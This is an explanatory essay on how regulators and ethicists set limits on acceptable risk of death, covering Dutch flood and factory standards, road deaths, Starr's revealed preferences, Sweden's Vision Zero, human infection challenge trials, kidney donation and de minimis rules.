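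The 1 in 100,000 limit gives everyone a minimum level of protection. The government planned to set stricter standards where a flood would kill many people, do great economic damage or disable vital infrastructure. Under its 2014 proposals, the maximum yearly chance of failure for a stretch of dike ranged from 1 in 300 to 1 in 100,000.

### Why more risk from water than from factories?

The flood limit allows ten times as much risk as the plant limit, and the real gap is probably wider. The plant calculation assumes that nobody flees, whereas the planned flood calculation took account of people's ability to save themselves.

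One official explanation for the different limits is based on choice and benefit. In the model that TU Delft describes, government advisers started from a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, roughly young men's risk of dying in traffic, and adjusted it for how voluntary an activity is and how much people benefit from it. Exposure to floods and factory accidents is involuntary, but people get some benefit from living in a prosperous delta, so the limit for floods is 1 in 100,000. The model assumes that a factory's neighbours get no benefit, so their limit is 1 in a million. *Derivation of new safety standards in the Netherlands* adds that flooding is a more "natural" hazard and exposes people on a different scale.

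The argument from benefit is weak, because neighbours may work at the factory or buy its fuel. It also fits badly with the plant policy. The Health Council of the Netherlands' *Principles of radiation protection* (1994) pointed out that the policy was to judge a source by its risk, without considering benefits. Like HSE's limit for workers, the model also assumes that people accept the risks they have put up with.

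Flood risk is only partly natural, because the government decides how high the dikes are. As the Health Council of the Netherlands put it in 1996, a government that decides not to raise them has in effect taken a position on which risks are tolerable.

Cost better explains why the flood limit is looser than the plant limit. Planners can keep new houses away from a plant, but they can't move half the country away from the sea. RIVM saw the same conflict between equal protection and efficiency at airports, where the government also settled for 1 in 100,000. But the number of people exposed to floods is also a reason to spend more on protecting them. If 10 million people faced the maximum risk the flood limit allows, about 100 would die in an average year, compared with about one death every 27 years among 37,000 people at the plant limit.

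The difference is much larger for disasters. Even the strictest of the proposed dike standards allowed a 1 in 100,000 chance of a flood each year. If that flood killed 1,000 people, it would be 10,000 times more likely than the guideline allows for an equally deadly accident at a single plant. Roels and colleagues noted in 2014 that floods could kill many thousands even if every dike met the old standards, and that policymakers had never considered whether such death tolls were acceptable.

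### The road to 2050 and the rising sea

At first, the new limit was far from being met. If a dike has a 1 in 100 chance of failing each year and a failure would kill 1% of residents, each resident's risk is 1 in 10,000 a year, ten times the limit. If nobody strengthened that dike until 2050, the risk of death over the 33 years from 2017 would add up to 0.33%, four times the risk from 80 years at the limit. The order in which engineers strengthen the dikes therefore matters as well as the deadline.

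Rising seas make a fixed yearly limit harder to meet. Van Dantzig estimated that at Hook of Holland, a flood level 75 cm higher is ten times less likely. If that holds, a 75 cm rise in sea level makes any given flood level ten times more likely, and a 1.5 metre rise makes it a hundred times more likely. Rivers behave differently, but the same problem arises if their peak flows increase.

Suppose a coastal dike has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being overtopped this year and sinks relative to the sea at van Dantzig's 70 cm a century. If nobody raises it, the yearly chance will be about 1 in 1,800 after 80 years. The chance of at least one overtopping during those 80 years will be 2.1%, compared with 0.8% if the yearly chance stayed constant. Dutch engineers have usually added about half a metre as a margin for uncertainty, which would offset about 70 years of sinking at this rate. After that, the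 country has to keep raising its dikes for as long as the sea rises to hold the yearly risk constant.

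## Road deaths as a yardstick for other risks

The Dutch advisers who compared the risks of floods and factories started from young men's risk of dying in traffic, and HSE checked its upper limit on risk to the public against Britain's road death rate. Roads are an attractive comparison because nearly everyone uses them and few people worry much about the risk. But the comparison can justify a limit only if people really accept that risk and would accept a similar one from other hazards.

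### How dangerous the roads are

The table divides road deaths in 2025 by population. The last column assumes that the rate stays the same for 80 years.

| Country | Road deaths in 2025 | Yearly risk | Risk over 80 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | 1,538 | 1 in 44,000 | 0.18% (1 in 550) |
| United States | 36,640 | 1 in 9,300 | 0.86% (1 in 120) |
| Sweden | 203 | 1 in 52,000 | 0.15% (1 in 650) |

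The British count comes from the government's final figures, as reported by the transport research company TRL (2026). The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, estimated the American count in *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026). The Swedish count comes from the official statistics in Trafikanalys' *Vägtrafikskador 2025* (2026).

An American's lifetime risk of dying on the roads is about the same as the risk from 80 years at HSE's ceiling of 1 in 10,000 a year. Britain's average road risk also matched that ceiling in 1992, when HSE defended it, but has since fallen to less than a quarter of the ceiling. A British limit no higher than the average road risk would now have to be more than four times stricter.

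A risk limit tied to road deaths also loosens when road deaths rise. American road deaths rose by about a third between 2014 and 2021, from 32,744 to 43,230, before falling for four years. That rise did not justify letting a chemical plant impose a third more risk on its neighbours in 2021.

For children born today, the lifetime figures are too high if the roads keep getting safer. Sweden's road death rate has fallen by 71% since 2000, or about 5% a year. If it kept falling at that pace, a Swedish newborn's risk over 80 years would be about 1 in 2,600 instead of 1 in 650.

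National averages partly reflect how far people drive. A comparison of NHTSA's figures for 2024 with those in the Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties Great Britain, annual report* (2025) shows that Americans were nearly five times as likely as Britons to die on the roads, but the death rate per mile driven was only two and a half times as high. Averages also hide large differences between people. In Britain, motorcyclists died more than 40 times as often per mile travelled as people in cars. A motorcyclist with the average risk per mile who rode 5,000 miles a year would have a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 1,700, nearly six times HSE's ceiling for the public. A quarter of the people who died on British roads were pedestrians, so driving also endangers people outside vehicles.

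### Starr's argument from past behaviour

In 1969 Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to turn such comparisons into a general method. In an article in *Science*, he argued that a society learns by trial and error to balance a technology's benefits against the deaths it causes. A government could then use accident records to estimate how much risk people accept, and judge new technologies such as nuclear power against that level.

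Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, list Starr's main findings:

- People accept risks they choose that are roughly 1,000 times greater than risks they don't choose.
- The risk of dying from disease seems to be a psychological yardstick for other risks. Motoring, for example, became nearly universal in America as its risk fell to about that level.
- The acceptable risk rises with the third power of the benefit, so people would accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

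Starr measured risk per hour of exposure, which matters when the hazard is a plant next door. Someone who drives for an hour a day is exposed to the risk of driving for 365 hours a year, while someone who never leaves home is exposed to the plant for 8,760. If the two hazards are equally dangerous per hour, the plant's yearly risk is 24 times higher.

Otway and Cohen reworked Starr's data and could not reproduce his third-power law. Part of his evidence was that accident rates among miners rose with about the cube of their hourly pay. Miners would earn something even for safe work, so Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour for ordinary labour and found that the remaining pay rose roughly in proportion to the risk. For other activities, Starr's data fitted a power of 1.8 for voluntary risks and about 6 for involuntary ones. The figure for involuntary risks came from only three data points,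 one of which was motor vehicles. Classing motor vehicles as an involuntary risk seems odd for drivers, though it makes more sense for pedestrians.

The benefit estimates were just as fragile. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per person by estimating how much national income would be lost without it. Otway and Cohen noted that a value based on the utilities' own output would be at most $100. If acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit, that tenfold difference changes the acceptable risk a thousandfold, as much as Starr's gap between voluntary and involuntary risks.

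Otway and Cohen also doubted that the growth in car travel showed people responding to greater safety. Car travel had grown about sevenfold while incomes had grown about fourfold, so many people may have started driving simply because they could afford to. They agreed that control over a risk seems to matter to people, but thought any specific estimate of how much it matters was speculative. Starr had included caveats too, but people who cited him often left them out.

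### Asking people instead

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and three colleagues tested Starr's approach by asking people what they thought of existing risks. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, 76 people from the League of Women Voters in Oregon, including some members' husbands, judged 30 activities and technologies. Some rated each one's benefit to society, and others rated its risk of death. Everyone then said whether each risk was too high, acceptable or lower than it needed to be, and by what factor it should change.

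Participants judged most of the risks too high, even though the instructions defined an acceptable risk as one where extra safety would not be worth its cost. Existing risks bore little relation to perceived benefits, contrary to Starr's theory, but the risks that participants called acceptable rose with those benefits. Participants apparently shared Starr's view that a greater benefit justifies a greater risk, but didn't think that society had already found the right balance.

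For *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016), Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the survey online in 2013 with 83 Americans from more varied backgrounds, and excluded eight who had not read the instructions. The table shows how many times safer each activity would have to be, on average, for its risk to be acceptable. A figure below 1 means participants would have accepted more risk.

| Activity | Participants who had rated risks | Participants who had rated benefits |
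|---|---|---|
| Police work | 12.4 | 14.7 |
| Skiing | 12.1 | 7.1 |
| Motor vehicles | 7.9 | 4.7 |
| Nuclear power | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Handguns | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Smoking | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Commercial aviation | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Both groups wanted less risk from 18 of the 30 activities. Some of the answers would make strange policy, since few people would give safer skiing priority over reducing smoking. With so few participants, a handful of extreme answers could have produced the high figure for skiing, and an average near 1 for handguns may conceal strong disagreement. The survey is more useful as evidence that people don't endorse every risk they live with than as a source of numbers for limits.

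The lower of the participants' two figures for motor vehicles is at least realistic. If American roads became 4.7 times safer, the yearly risk of death would be about 1 in 44,000, a level Britain has already achieved. However, participants were judging the risk as they perceived it, not the official statistics.

### From "tolerated" to "tolerable"

People may keep using a dangerous road because they have no other way to get to work, because they don't know the risk, or because they think it applies only to worse drivers. Individual drivers also can't rebuild a junction or make everyone else slow down. Their behaviour shows that they prefer driving to staying at home, but it doesn't show that they find the number of deaths acceptable.

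Governments also keep changing speed limits, cars and junctions to reduce the road death rate. Sweden cut its rate by 71% from its 2000 level, which it would have had little reason to do if Swedes had found that level acceptable. A risk that people are working to reduce fits HSE's definition of tolerable only while that work continues, so a regulator who uses the road death rate as a benchmark for another hazard must also keep working to reduce the risk from that hazard.

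In the survey by Finkel and Johnson, the typical American called a lifetime risk of 1 in 570 from an involuntary exposure intolerable. The average Briton's lifetime risk on the roads is similar, at about 1 in 550. The two groups may be judging different things, because drivers have some control over the risk and benefit from the trip. If so, a regulator can learn little from the road figure about what people would accept from a factory. Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, argued that anyone judging a risk should consider the benefits of the technology that causes it and the views of everyone exposed. Whether a share in the benefits is enough to justify imposing a risk is a separate ethical question.

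The comparison also ignores addition. A new hazard that is exactly as dangerous as the roads doubles a person's total from the two.

A better argument for looking at the roads is that the same money can prevent more deaths in one place than in another. If £1 million would prevent one death at a chemical plant or three on the roads, spending it on the roads saves two more lives. This is a reason to put a similar value on preventing a death in different places, as HSE did when it took its figure from the transport ministry. Using the same value doesn't imply that the remaining risks should be equal, because it leads to a much lower risk where safety is cheap, as it often is when planners choose a site for new houses.

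### One trip or fifty years of trips

Drivers face the risk of an accident one trip at a time. In the 1970s most Americans didn't wear seat belts, although most knew that belts worked. In *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (1978), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein suggested that this was because the risk on any one trip was too small to worry about. They estimated that one trip in 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident and one in 100,000 in a disabling injury. Drivers who did buckle up found after every safe trip that they hadn't needed to.

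Their earlier work on insurance supported the same conclusion. In a farming game, players could insure against several hazards, each with the same expected loss and a $500 premium. While 73% of players insured against a 25% chance of losing $1,980, only 33% insured against a 0.2% chance of losing $247,500, which was enough to lose the farm.

The average American made about 800 car trips a year, or 40,000 over 50 years of driving. Slovic and colleagues treated the trips as independent and calculated that, over those 50 years, a person had about a 1% chance of a fatal accident and a 33% chance of at least one disabling injury. They wondered whether these figures would persuade people who ignored the risk of a single trip.

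The researchers recruited 38 men and 41 women, mostly students, through a university newspaper and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group read the odds for a single trip and a statement that such a small risk made seat belts unnecessary. The other read the odds for 40,000 trips and a statement that such a high risk made belts important. Beforehand, the groups did not differ in how often they wore belts or how effective they thought belts were.

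| Response | Single-trip group | 50-year group |
|---|---|---|
| Expected to change their use of seat belts (50-year group: to wear them more) | 10% (4 of 41) | 39% |
| Favoured a law requiring seat belts or air bags | 54% | 78% |

Everyone later saw both sets of odds with both statements, and 80% found the case for belts more convincing.

The experiment can't separate the effect of the numbers from that of the statements. Telling people that belts are "quite important" might have persuaded some of them without figures. The study also measured intentions straight after the message. Slovic and colleagues called it exploratory and warned that years of safe trips might wear the effect away, in which case only laws or automatic devices would protect most motorists.

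Schwalm and Slovic (1982) assigned 285 people to eight groups in a larger follow-up for the American government, *Development and Test of a Motivational Approach and Materials*. Five groups saw or heard advertisements built around the lifetime risk, including the claim that one in three people would be seriously injured. The other three groups got a seat belt advertisement without the risk figures, a film about drunk driving, or no message.

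Among people who received both the television and radio versions of the lifetime message, 31% later reported wearing belts more often. The figure was between 11% and 24% for those who received only one version, 14% for the drunk-driving film, 9% for the ordinary belt advertisement and 6% for no message. These differences were statistically significant overall, but some of the lifetime messages did no better than a film that didn't mention belts. The lifetime figures should have had most effect on the belief that accidents are too unlikely to make belts worthwhile, but the groups did not differ significantly in how much that belief changed.

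Schwalm and Slovic also observed whether participants wore seat belts. Belt use rose dramatically during the experiment, but they couldn't attribute the rise to any particular message and suspected that the experiment itself had caused it. So there is fairly good evidence that a lifetime figure changes what people say, but only weak evidence that it changes their behavior.

Adding up the trips doesn't by itself strengthen the case for a seat belt, because the effort adds up too. Suppose that a belt halves the chance of dying, that a typical death takes away 40 years of life, and that buckling up takes five seconds. The belt then adds an average of three minutes of life per trip. Over 40,000 trips, buckling up takes 56 hours and adds about 2,000 hours of life. In both cases, the time gained is 36 times the time spent. People who skip the belt because one trip is safe are therefore making a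 mistake even on that trip, though the mistake is easier to see over a longer period.

The period over which a regulator states a risk limit can influence the public without changing the level of risk allowed. A ceiling of 1 in 10,000 a year sounds stricter than one of 1 in 125 over 80 years, although they are the same.

### Sweden's refusal to name an acceptable number

In 1997 the Swedish parliament adopted Vision Zero, the aim that nobody should be killed or seriously injured on the roads. Under the policy, no number of road deaths is acceptable in exchange for mobility. Since people will always make mistakes, the designers of roads and vehicles are expected to ensure that a mistake doesn't kill anyone, for instance by separating oncoming traffic or lowering speeds where cars and pedestrians mix.

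Sweden's 203 road deaths in 2025 were the fewest since the Second World War. The country's statistics have left out suicides since 2010, so the 71% fall in the death rate since 2000 is slightly exaggerated. Vision Zero's contribution is harder to estimate, because cars and emergency medicine have improved in many countries, and Britain's death rate is only a little higher than Sweden's.

Sweden is still far from zero road deaths. *Kort sammanfattning av Analysrapporten 2024*, from the national transport administration, Trafikverket, gives an interim target of at most 133 deaths in 2030, which would require cuts of about 8% a year from the 2025 level. Deaths have fallen by about 4.2% a year since 2000, more slowly than the death rate because the population has grown. At that pace there would be about 164 deaths in 2030 and 70 in 2050. The European Union has adopted the same vision and aims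 to reach zero by 2050, but POLIS's *EU road deaths decline in 2025 but progress remains slow* reports about 19,400 deaths across the EU in 2025, only 3% fewer than the year before.

Critics can fairly say that zero road deaths is unattainable for a whole country with cars. Small areas sometimes manage it for a year, but partly by luck. The island county of Gotland had no road deaths in 2025, yet its death rate over the past ten years was among the highest in Sweden. The figures for children are more encouraging. Nine died in 2025, none of them inside a car, lorry or bus.

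A goal can be useful even if nobody reaches it, as long as people can move towards it and measure their progress. Doctors don't set an acceptable number of deaths from surgical mistakes, and nobody calls them irrational for trying to prevent every one. An official target of 200 road deaths, by contrast, might lead people to think the work was finished once deaths fell to that number.

The charge of irrationality is harder to answer when it concerns cost. If preventing the last road death cost as much as saving twenty hospital patients, a government that put the roads first would save one person instead of twenty. Defenders of Vision Zero can reply that the goal doesn't require unlimited spending, and that governments may use cost to decide which improvements to make first and how quickly. This makes the policy reasonable, but a government then can't work out how much to spend from the goal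 alone. Sweden has to decide this every year, and some people die who would have lived if it had spent more.

The remaining disagreement is about what to call those deaths. Under a limit like HSE's, a risk can be tolerable once further precautions would cost too much, while Vision Zero regards the deaths as a failure that the country has not yet corrected. A government that accepts Vision Zero can't also defend the risk from a factory as no greater than the risk on the roads.

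## One-off risks accepted by volunteers in infection trials

In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect healthy volunteers to learn how a disease behaves or whether a vaccine works. The volunteers usually take one larger risk, unlike drivers, who take a very small risk thousands of times. Volunteers seldom benefit medically, so the trial's value to other people has to justify the risk.

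### Yellow fever in Cuba

In 1900 the US Army sent a commission under Major Walter Reed to Cuba to find the cause of yellow fever. There was no treatment, and the disease killed an estimated 10–60% of patients (Miller and Joffe, 2009, *Limits to research risks*). The Cuban doctor Carlos Finlay had argued that mosquitoes spread it. The commission tested this by letting mosquitoes that had fed on patients bite volunteers, including some of its own members.

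The commission's reports, reprinted in *Solving the Mystery of Yellow Fever* (Pierce and Writer, 2001), describe how one member, Jesse Lazear, died. A contaminated mosquito bit him in August without effect, so when another settled on his hand in a yellow fever ward in September, he let it finish feeding. He died twelve days later.

Reed then opened a quarantined camp and gave volunteers a written contract for $100 in gold, plus another $100 if they caught yellow fever. Volunteers who left early forfeited the money. Claude Moore Health Sciences Library's *The U.S. Army Yellow Fever Commission in Cuba* recounts that several Spanish volunteers left anyway after four men fell ill within a week. Reed thought they showed "the soundest judgment".

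The contract admitted that yellow fever would endanger the volunteer's life, but claimed that he could not avoid catching it in Cuba anyway. The commission's own figures suggest otherwise. Of the roughly 1,400 people at the nearby army barracks, nearly all without immunity, 13 caught the disease outside the experiments in five and a half months, or about 1 in 110. The risk was probably higher in Havana, where there was an epidemic, but a volunteer who believed the contract would have underestimated how much the experiment added to his risk.

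All 14 people infected in the camp experiments recovered. At a death rate of 10%, the chance of all 14 surviving is only 23%, so they were partly lucky, or else good care and their youth made the disease less deadly. In 1901 doctors in Havana began new experiments to find out whether deliberate infection made people immune (Hektoen International, 2019). Three volunteers died: two Spanish immigrants and Clara Maass, a 25-year-old American nurse (Chaves-Carballo, 2013, *Clara Maass, Yellow Fever and Human Experimentation*).

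### The COVID-19 trial of 2021

Between March and July 2021, researchers in London dripped the coronavirus into the noses of 36 volunteers aged 18 to 29. Two turned out to have antibodies already. Of the other 34, 18 became infected and 15 lost some of their sense of smell, but none had a serious adverse event (Killingley, Mann and Kalinova, 2022, *Safety, tolerability and viral kinetics during SARS-CoV-2 human challenge*).

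An earlier version of the paper, by Killingley, Mann and colleagues, describes the safeguards. Doctors excluded anyone with a known risk factor for severe COVID-19. They exposed three people to the virus first, then seven more, and gave the antiviral drug remdesivir to the six of these ten who became infected. An independent committee reviewed the results before the trial continued without the drug. Volunteers stayed in single rooms under 24-hour monitoring for at least two weeks. The doctors also had an antibody treatment ready, but nobody needed it. Five volunteers still had problems with smell after six months.

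A trial this small can't show that the risk of death was low. If each infection had a 1 in 100 chance of killing the volunteer, there would still be an 83% chance that all 18 survived. *Assessing Risk Thresholds in Controlled Human Infection Models (CHIM)* (Nord-Bronzyk, Young and colleagues, 2026) cites a more reassuring record, a review of 276 challenge trials from 1980 to 2021 in which more than 15,000 people took part and nobody died. But if each of them had faced a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, there would still have been a 22% chance of no deaths.

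Researchers therefore have to estimate the risk of death from data on ordinary infections. In 2021 the charity 1Day Sooner estimated it at about 1 in 10,000 for a healthy young volunteer, based on death rates among similar people outside trials. By 2025 the bioethicists Nir Eyal and David Wendler estimated it at about 1 in 540,000, because the virus had become much less lethal.

### Comparing trials with other accepted risks

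Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues distinguish three approaches to limiting risk in challenge trials. A committee can compare a trial's risks with those society already accepts, ask the community, or set no ceiling and weigh each trial's risks against its benefits.

The argument for comparing risks is that similar risks should be treated similarly. If hospitals let a healthy adult risk death to give a stranger a kidney, a committee needs a good reason to stop the same adult from taking an equal risk to help develop a vaccine.

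The bioethicist David Resnik proposed a ceiling of a 1% chance of death, permanent disability or other serious harm. This is close to an American's lifetime chance of dying in a car crash, which Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues give as 1 in 95. They put the risk of a single car ride at no more than 1 in 300,000, so a ceiling based on driving could vary more than 3,000-fold depending on whether it uses one ride or a lifetime. They suggest lifetime risks may be a better comparison because people usually join a challenge trial only once. But a volunteer would accept the whole 1% for a single study, while people accept the lifetime risk of driving in return for decades of travel.

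Miller and Joffe object that a risk society permits is not necessarily one it ought to permit. Comparing a trial's risk with the risks of other activities can also give unclear answers. Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues imagine a dengue trial with a 0.02% chance of a serious adverse event and no reliable treatment. They conclude that the comparison would probably count against the trial, because its risk is borderline. But by their own figures the trial should pass, since serious adverse events occurred at a rate of just under 0.2% in past challenge trials, almost ten times higher.

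### Kidney donors and dangerous jobs

Organ donation is the most common comparison because donors, like trial volunteers, take a medical risk to help someone else. Miller and Joffe put the risk of death from donating a kidney or part of a lung or liver at 0.03–0.5%.

Kidney donation has since become safer. *Thirty-Year Trends in Perioperative Mortality Risk for Living Kidney Donors* (Massie, 2024) reports that about 3 in 10,000 American donors died within 90 days of donating from 1993 to 2012, but only 0.9 in 10,000 did from 2013 to 2022, when five of 58,656 died. With so few deaths, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.3 to 2 in 10,000.

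In 2021, 1Day Sooner could describe its estimate of the risk in a COVID-19 trial as a third of the risk of donating a kidney. By the newer death rate for kidney donors, the two risks are about equal. A limit on trial risk tied to the current donor death rate would have become three times stricter because surgeons improved, even though infection trials had not changed. The older rate is better evidence of what hospitals will tolerate, since they accepted donors at that risk for two decades.

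The risk depends even more on which organ is donated. *Three Decades of Living Liver Donor Outcomes* reports that 0.1% of living liver donors died within 90 days of donating, although the risk has fallen since the early years.

| Risk | Chance of death |
|---|---|
| HSE's yearly limit for workers | 1 in 1,000 |
| Donating part of a liver | about 1 in 1,000 |
| A year in the US military (all causes) | 1 in 2,700 |
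| Donating a kidney, 1993–2012 | 1 in 3,400 |
| COVID-19 challenge trial (2021 estimate) | 1 in 10,000 |
| Donating a kidney, 2013–2022 | 1 in 12,000 |
| A year in British farming, forestry or fishing (1999/2000, excluding sea fishing) | 1 in 13,000 |

By these figures, a trial with a 1 in 10,000 risk of death is somewhat more dangerous than a year of work on a British farm, and carries a tenth of the highest yearly risk HSE would tolerate at work. Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues also cite a figure for firefighters of 3.4 deaths per 100,000 fires. This figure can't be used as a limit on one person's risk, because several firefighters usually attend each fire and each of them attends many fires.

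Kidney donation may also carry a risk that continues after the operation. *Evaluating Risk in Kidney Living Donors* describes a Norwegian study that found 30% higher mortality among donors than among a comparison group, and an American study that found no increase. If a donor's yearly risk of death would otherwise be 1 in 1,000, a 30% increase would add 3 in 10,000 every year, more than three times the current risk of death from the operation.

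Miller and Joffe think the main difference between organ donation and research is how certain the benefit is. A transplant very probably helps a particular patient, whereas a study may find nothing useful. They imagine healthy people giving up kidneys only for laboratory experiments, and expect ethics committees would hesitate to allow it even though the operation is the same. So a committee that accepts a 1 in 10,000 risk of death for a kidney donor need not accept that risk for every trial.

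### Asking the community

The second approach lets the people affected decide how much risk is too much. Researchers have an interest in running trials, so they shouldn't be the only judges. They also depend on public support, and Miller and Joffe say that deaths in earlier medical studies threatened that support.

But the community might veto a trial that informed adults want to join and that could save many people elsewhere. In a British survey by Grimwade and colleagues, the public was less willing than experts to let people join hypothetical challenge trials, at every level of risk. The survey did not produce a clear upper limit on acceptable risk. Consultation also takes time, which is scarce in a pandemic, and misinformation can distort people's views.

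Some of the researchers behind the three-way scheme have proposed screening public opinion for bias and checking it against ethical theories. This would return much of the decision to experts, because someone has to choose which opinions to discard. The case for a community veto seems strongest when a trial could infect bystanders, and weaker when quarantine confines the risk to people who have agreed to it.

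### No fixed ceiling

Most research rules require benefits to justify risks but set no maximum probability of death. Miller and Joffe defend this approach. They ask how much risk volunteers might take to help develop a vaccine against an avian influenza epidemic that could kill millions. Any ceiling chosen in advance might forbid a trial clearly worth running, and they doubt that anyone could find a non-arbitrary number. They suggest that Reed's experiments might be acceptable today in a comparable emergency.

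The obvious danger is that researchers could justify almost any risk by promising a large enough benefit. Williams and colleagues, whose proposal Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues describe, respond by demanding much more benefit as the risk rises. A low-risk trial need only be expected to do as much good as harm. For a high-risk trial, they propose

expected benefit ÷ expected harm ≥ 1,000 × *x*²

where *x* is each volunteer's risk divided by 1%. For risks below 1%, a high-risk trial still needs a ratio of 1,000. A trial with 100 volunteers at a 1% risk of death can expect one death, so it would have to save about 1,000 lives. At a 10% risk it can expect ten deaths and would have to save a million. Above 1%, doubling the risk requires eight times the benefit per volunteer. This is the reverse of Starr's claim that people accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

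In theory, the formula sets no upper limit on risk, but few high-risk trials could meet it. Its weakness is that it relies on an estimate of lives saved, which researchers can inflate more easily than they can hide a death. A fixed limit would protect volunteers from inflated estimates, but it would also block an occasional trial with real benefits.

Another argument against risk caps appeals to autonomy. The philosopher Robert Steel argues that protecting people from their own poor choices cannot justify a cap, provided the study respects what the volunteers value. His argument doesn't rule out a cap that protects public trust, and it depends on volunteers getting accurate information, which Reed's contract did not give his volunteers.

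### Is one trial the same as one year?

A volunteer who accepts a one-off 1 in 10,000 risk of death loses the same expected years of life as a worker of the same age who faces that risk for one year. But people usually spend more than one year at a plant or in a job. After 20 years, the worker's total risk is 0.2%, compared with 0.01% for a volunteer who joins only one trial. A limit for a single trial can therefore be looser than a yearly limit and still leave people with a lower total risk.

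Consent also makes a volunteer's risk easier to justify than the same risk to a neighbour who never agreed to it. The difference between a volunteer and a worker is less clear, because workers also choose their jobs and get paid.

The chance to withdraw protects workers more than volunteers in infection trials. A worker who learns that a job is more dangerous than expected can leave and avoid the remaining risk. Reed's volunteers could walk out before the next bite, but nobody can withdraw from an infection that has already begun. Under HSE's idea of a tolerable risk, somebody keeps the risk under review and reduces it, but this gives little protection to a person who takes the whole risk at once. In the London trial, the review after the first ten volunteers mainly protected those who came later.

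Most of the value of an infection trial goes to future patients, whereas a worker earns a wage and a plant's neighbours may use what it makes. Paying volunteers gives them something in return, but it may also attract people who would otherwise refuse the risk.

### The institution's count

The risk ends for each volunteer after the trial, but it continues for an institution that keeps recruiting. If 1,000 volunteers each face an independent risk of 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one death is

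1 − (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 9.5%

If each volunteer has a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, the chance of at least one death is 0.4% among 36 volunteers and 63% among 10,000. A centre that infected 100 new volunteers a year at this risk would have about a 1% chance of a death each year, and a 9.5% chance of at least one over ten years. Risk adds up in the same way across the larger number of American kidney donors. Each donor in the latest decade had a risk of death of about 1 in 12,000, and one donor died every two years on average.

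A limit on individual risk can ignore the number of volunteers, because having more of them doesn't make a trial more dangerous for any one person. The number does matter when deciding whether a whole research programme is worthwhile. Running more trials may be reasonable if each produces enough benefit to justify its expected deaths, but a second trial of the same question adds as much risk as the first and probably less knowledge. A death could also halt other trials, which a committee may overlook when it considers one study at a time. British regulators faced a similar problem with nuclear reactors, where each approval added little to the total risk.

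### Volunteers who enrol repeatedly

Some volunteers join trial after trial, so their risk is no longer one-off. Somebody who joins ten trials, each with a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, has a cumulative risk of about 0.1%, similar to that of donating part of a liver. Two such trials a year for 20 years would add up to 0.4%. The yearly risk would be 1 in 5,000, more than twice that of a British farm worker in 1999/2000, even if every committee had correctly judged its own trial to be safer than older kidney donations. Resnik's ceiling also applies to each study separately, so somebody who joins ten studies at 1% each has a 9.6% chance of serious harm.

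A shared register of volunteers would let committees see these totals and refuse people who had already taken a large risk. Counting trials would not be enough, because one infection can change the danger of the next. In a second British COVID-19 trial, researchers exposed 36 previously infected people to doses up to 10,000 times the lowest, and *Safety, tolerability, viral kinetics, and immune correlates of protection* reports that none developed a sustained infection. But with dengue, a second infection with a different type of the virus is more likely to be severe than the first.

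## The rule that very small risks may be ignored

Under a de minimis rule, decision-makers may ignore a risk if its probability is below some threshold, often one in a million. A volunteer who joins ten infection trials runs roughly ten times the risk that each trial's committee considered, and this total is even easier to miss when committees ignore small risks altogether.

Ignoring a risk differs from accepting it. Lundgren and Stefánsson point out in *Against the De Minimis Principle* (2020) that a patient may accept a medicine with a high risk of side effects because the benefit is large. The patient has weighed the risk, whereas someone who applies a de minimis rule excludes it without weighing it. HSE's level of 1 in a million a year came close to such a rule in 1992, but no longer did by 2001.

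### What the rule leaves out

In *Why De Minimis?*, the law professor Adler (2007) counts as de minimis any procedure in which the decision depends at least partly on whether an outcome's probability is below a low threshold. This definition covers several practices that work differently.

Some rules ignore outcomes that are improbable in any one year. American engineers have designed many levees to hold back a flood with a 1% chance of being exceeded each year, and have disregarded larger ones. Building codes often ignore earthquakes stronger than the one expected once every 475 years on average. These yearly chances add up. Over 80 years, the chance of at least one flood above the cut-off is 55%, and the chance of at least one earthquake above it is about 16%.

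Other rules ignore improbable theories about how a hazard causes harm. A toxicologist could draw endless curves linking dose to cancer risk, but has time to work with only a few. Adler thinks some such cut-off is unavoidable. It can still mislead if the discarded theories would all shift the risk estimate in the same direction. If ten rival theories each have a 1% chance of being right, and all predict more cancers, an analyst who drops them ignores a 10% chance that the substance is more dangerous than it looks.

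A de minimis rule can also save regulators' time. They make a quick estimate of the risk and carry out a full study only if it is above the threshold. Under the Clean Air Act, for example, EPA must consider tighter standards for an industry that emits a carcinogen if the most exposed person's added lifetime risk is above one in a million. Regulators can use a threshold this way without assuming that smaller risks are harmless, because they are only choosing to examine larger risks first.

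### Why people want such a rule

In *De Minimis Risk*, the risk analyst Fiksel complained that Congress often wrote absolute requirements that no regulator could meet. One was the ban on carcinogenic food additives, which the FDA made workable for livestock drugs by treating a one-in-a-million risk as no risk.

People also ordinarily ignore small risks. *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* (Smith, 2022) describes a cook who finds an ingredient missing and wonders whether to drive to the shops. The cook might think about the time, the effort and whether the shops are open, but probably not about the risk of killing somebody on the way.

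A further argument is that very small risks are too hard to measure. Lundgren and Stefánsson report a reply by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who imagined three substances that each raise the risk of death by half a percentage point. Suppose 1,000 people are exposed to each one:

- With the first, nobody would otherwise die of the disease, so all five deaths are traceable to the substance.
- With the second, 15 people die instead of 10, and nobody can tell which five the substance killed.
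- With the third, 105 die instead of 100, and the difference disappears among chance variations.

The substances are equally dangerous, so the difficulty of detecting deaths is a poor reason to ignore them. Adler adds that proof of who caused a death matters more to a court, which acts after the death, than to a regulator trying to prevent it.

### Ten thousand risks below the threshold

Suppose a worker handles a chemical on 10,000 days over a 45-year career, and each day carries a 0.9 in a million risk of death. With a threshold of one in a million, the employer may ignore every one of those days. But the cumulative risk is

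1 − (1 − 0.0000009)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.896%

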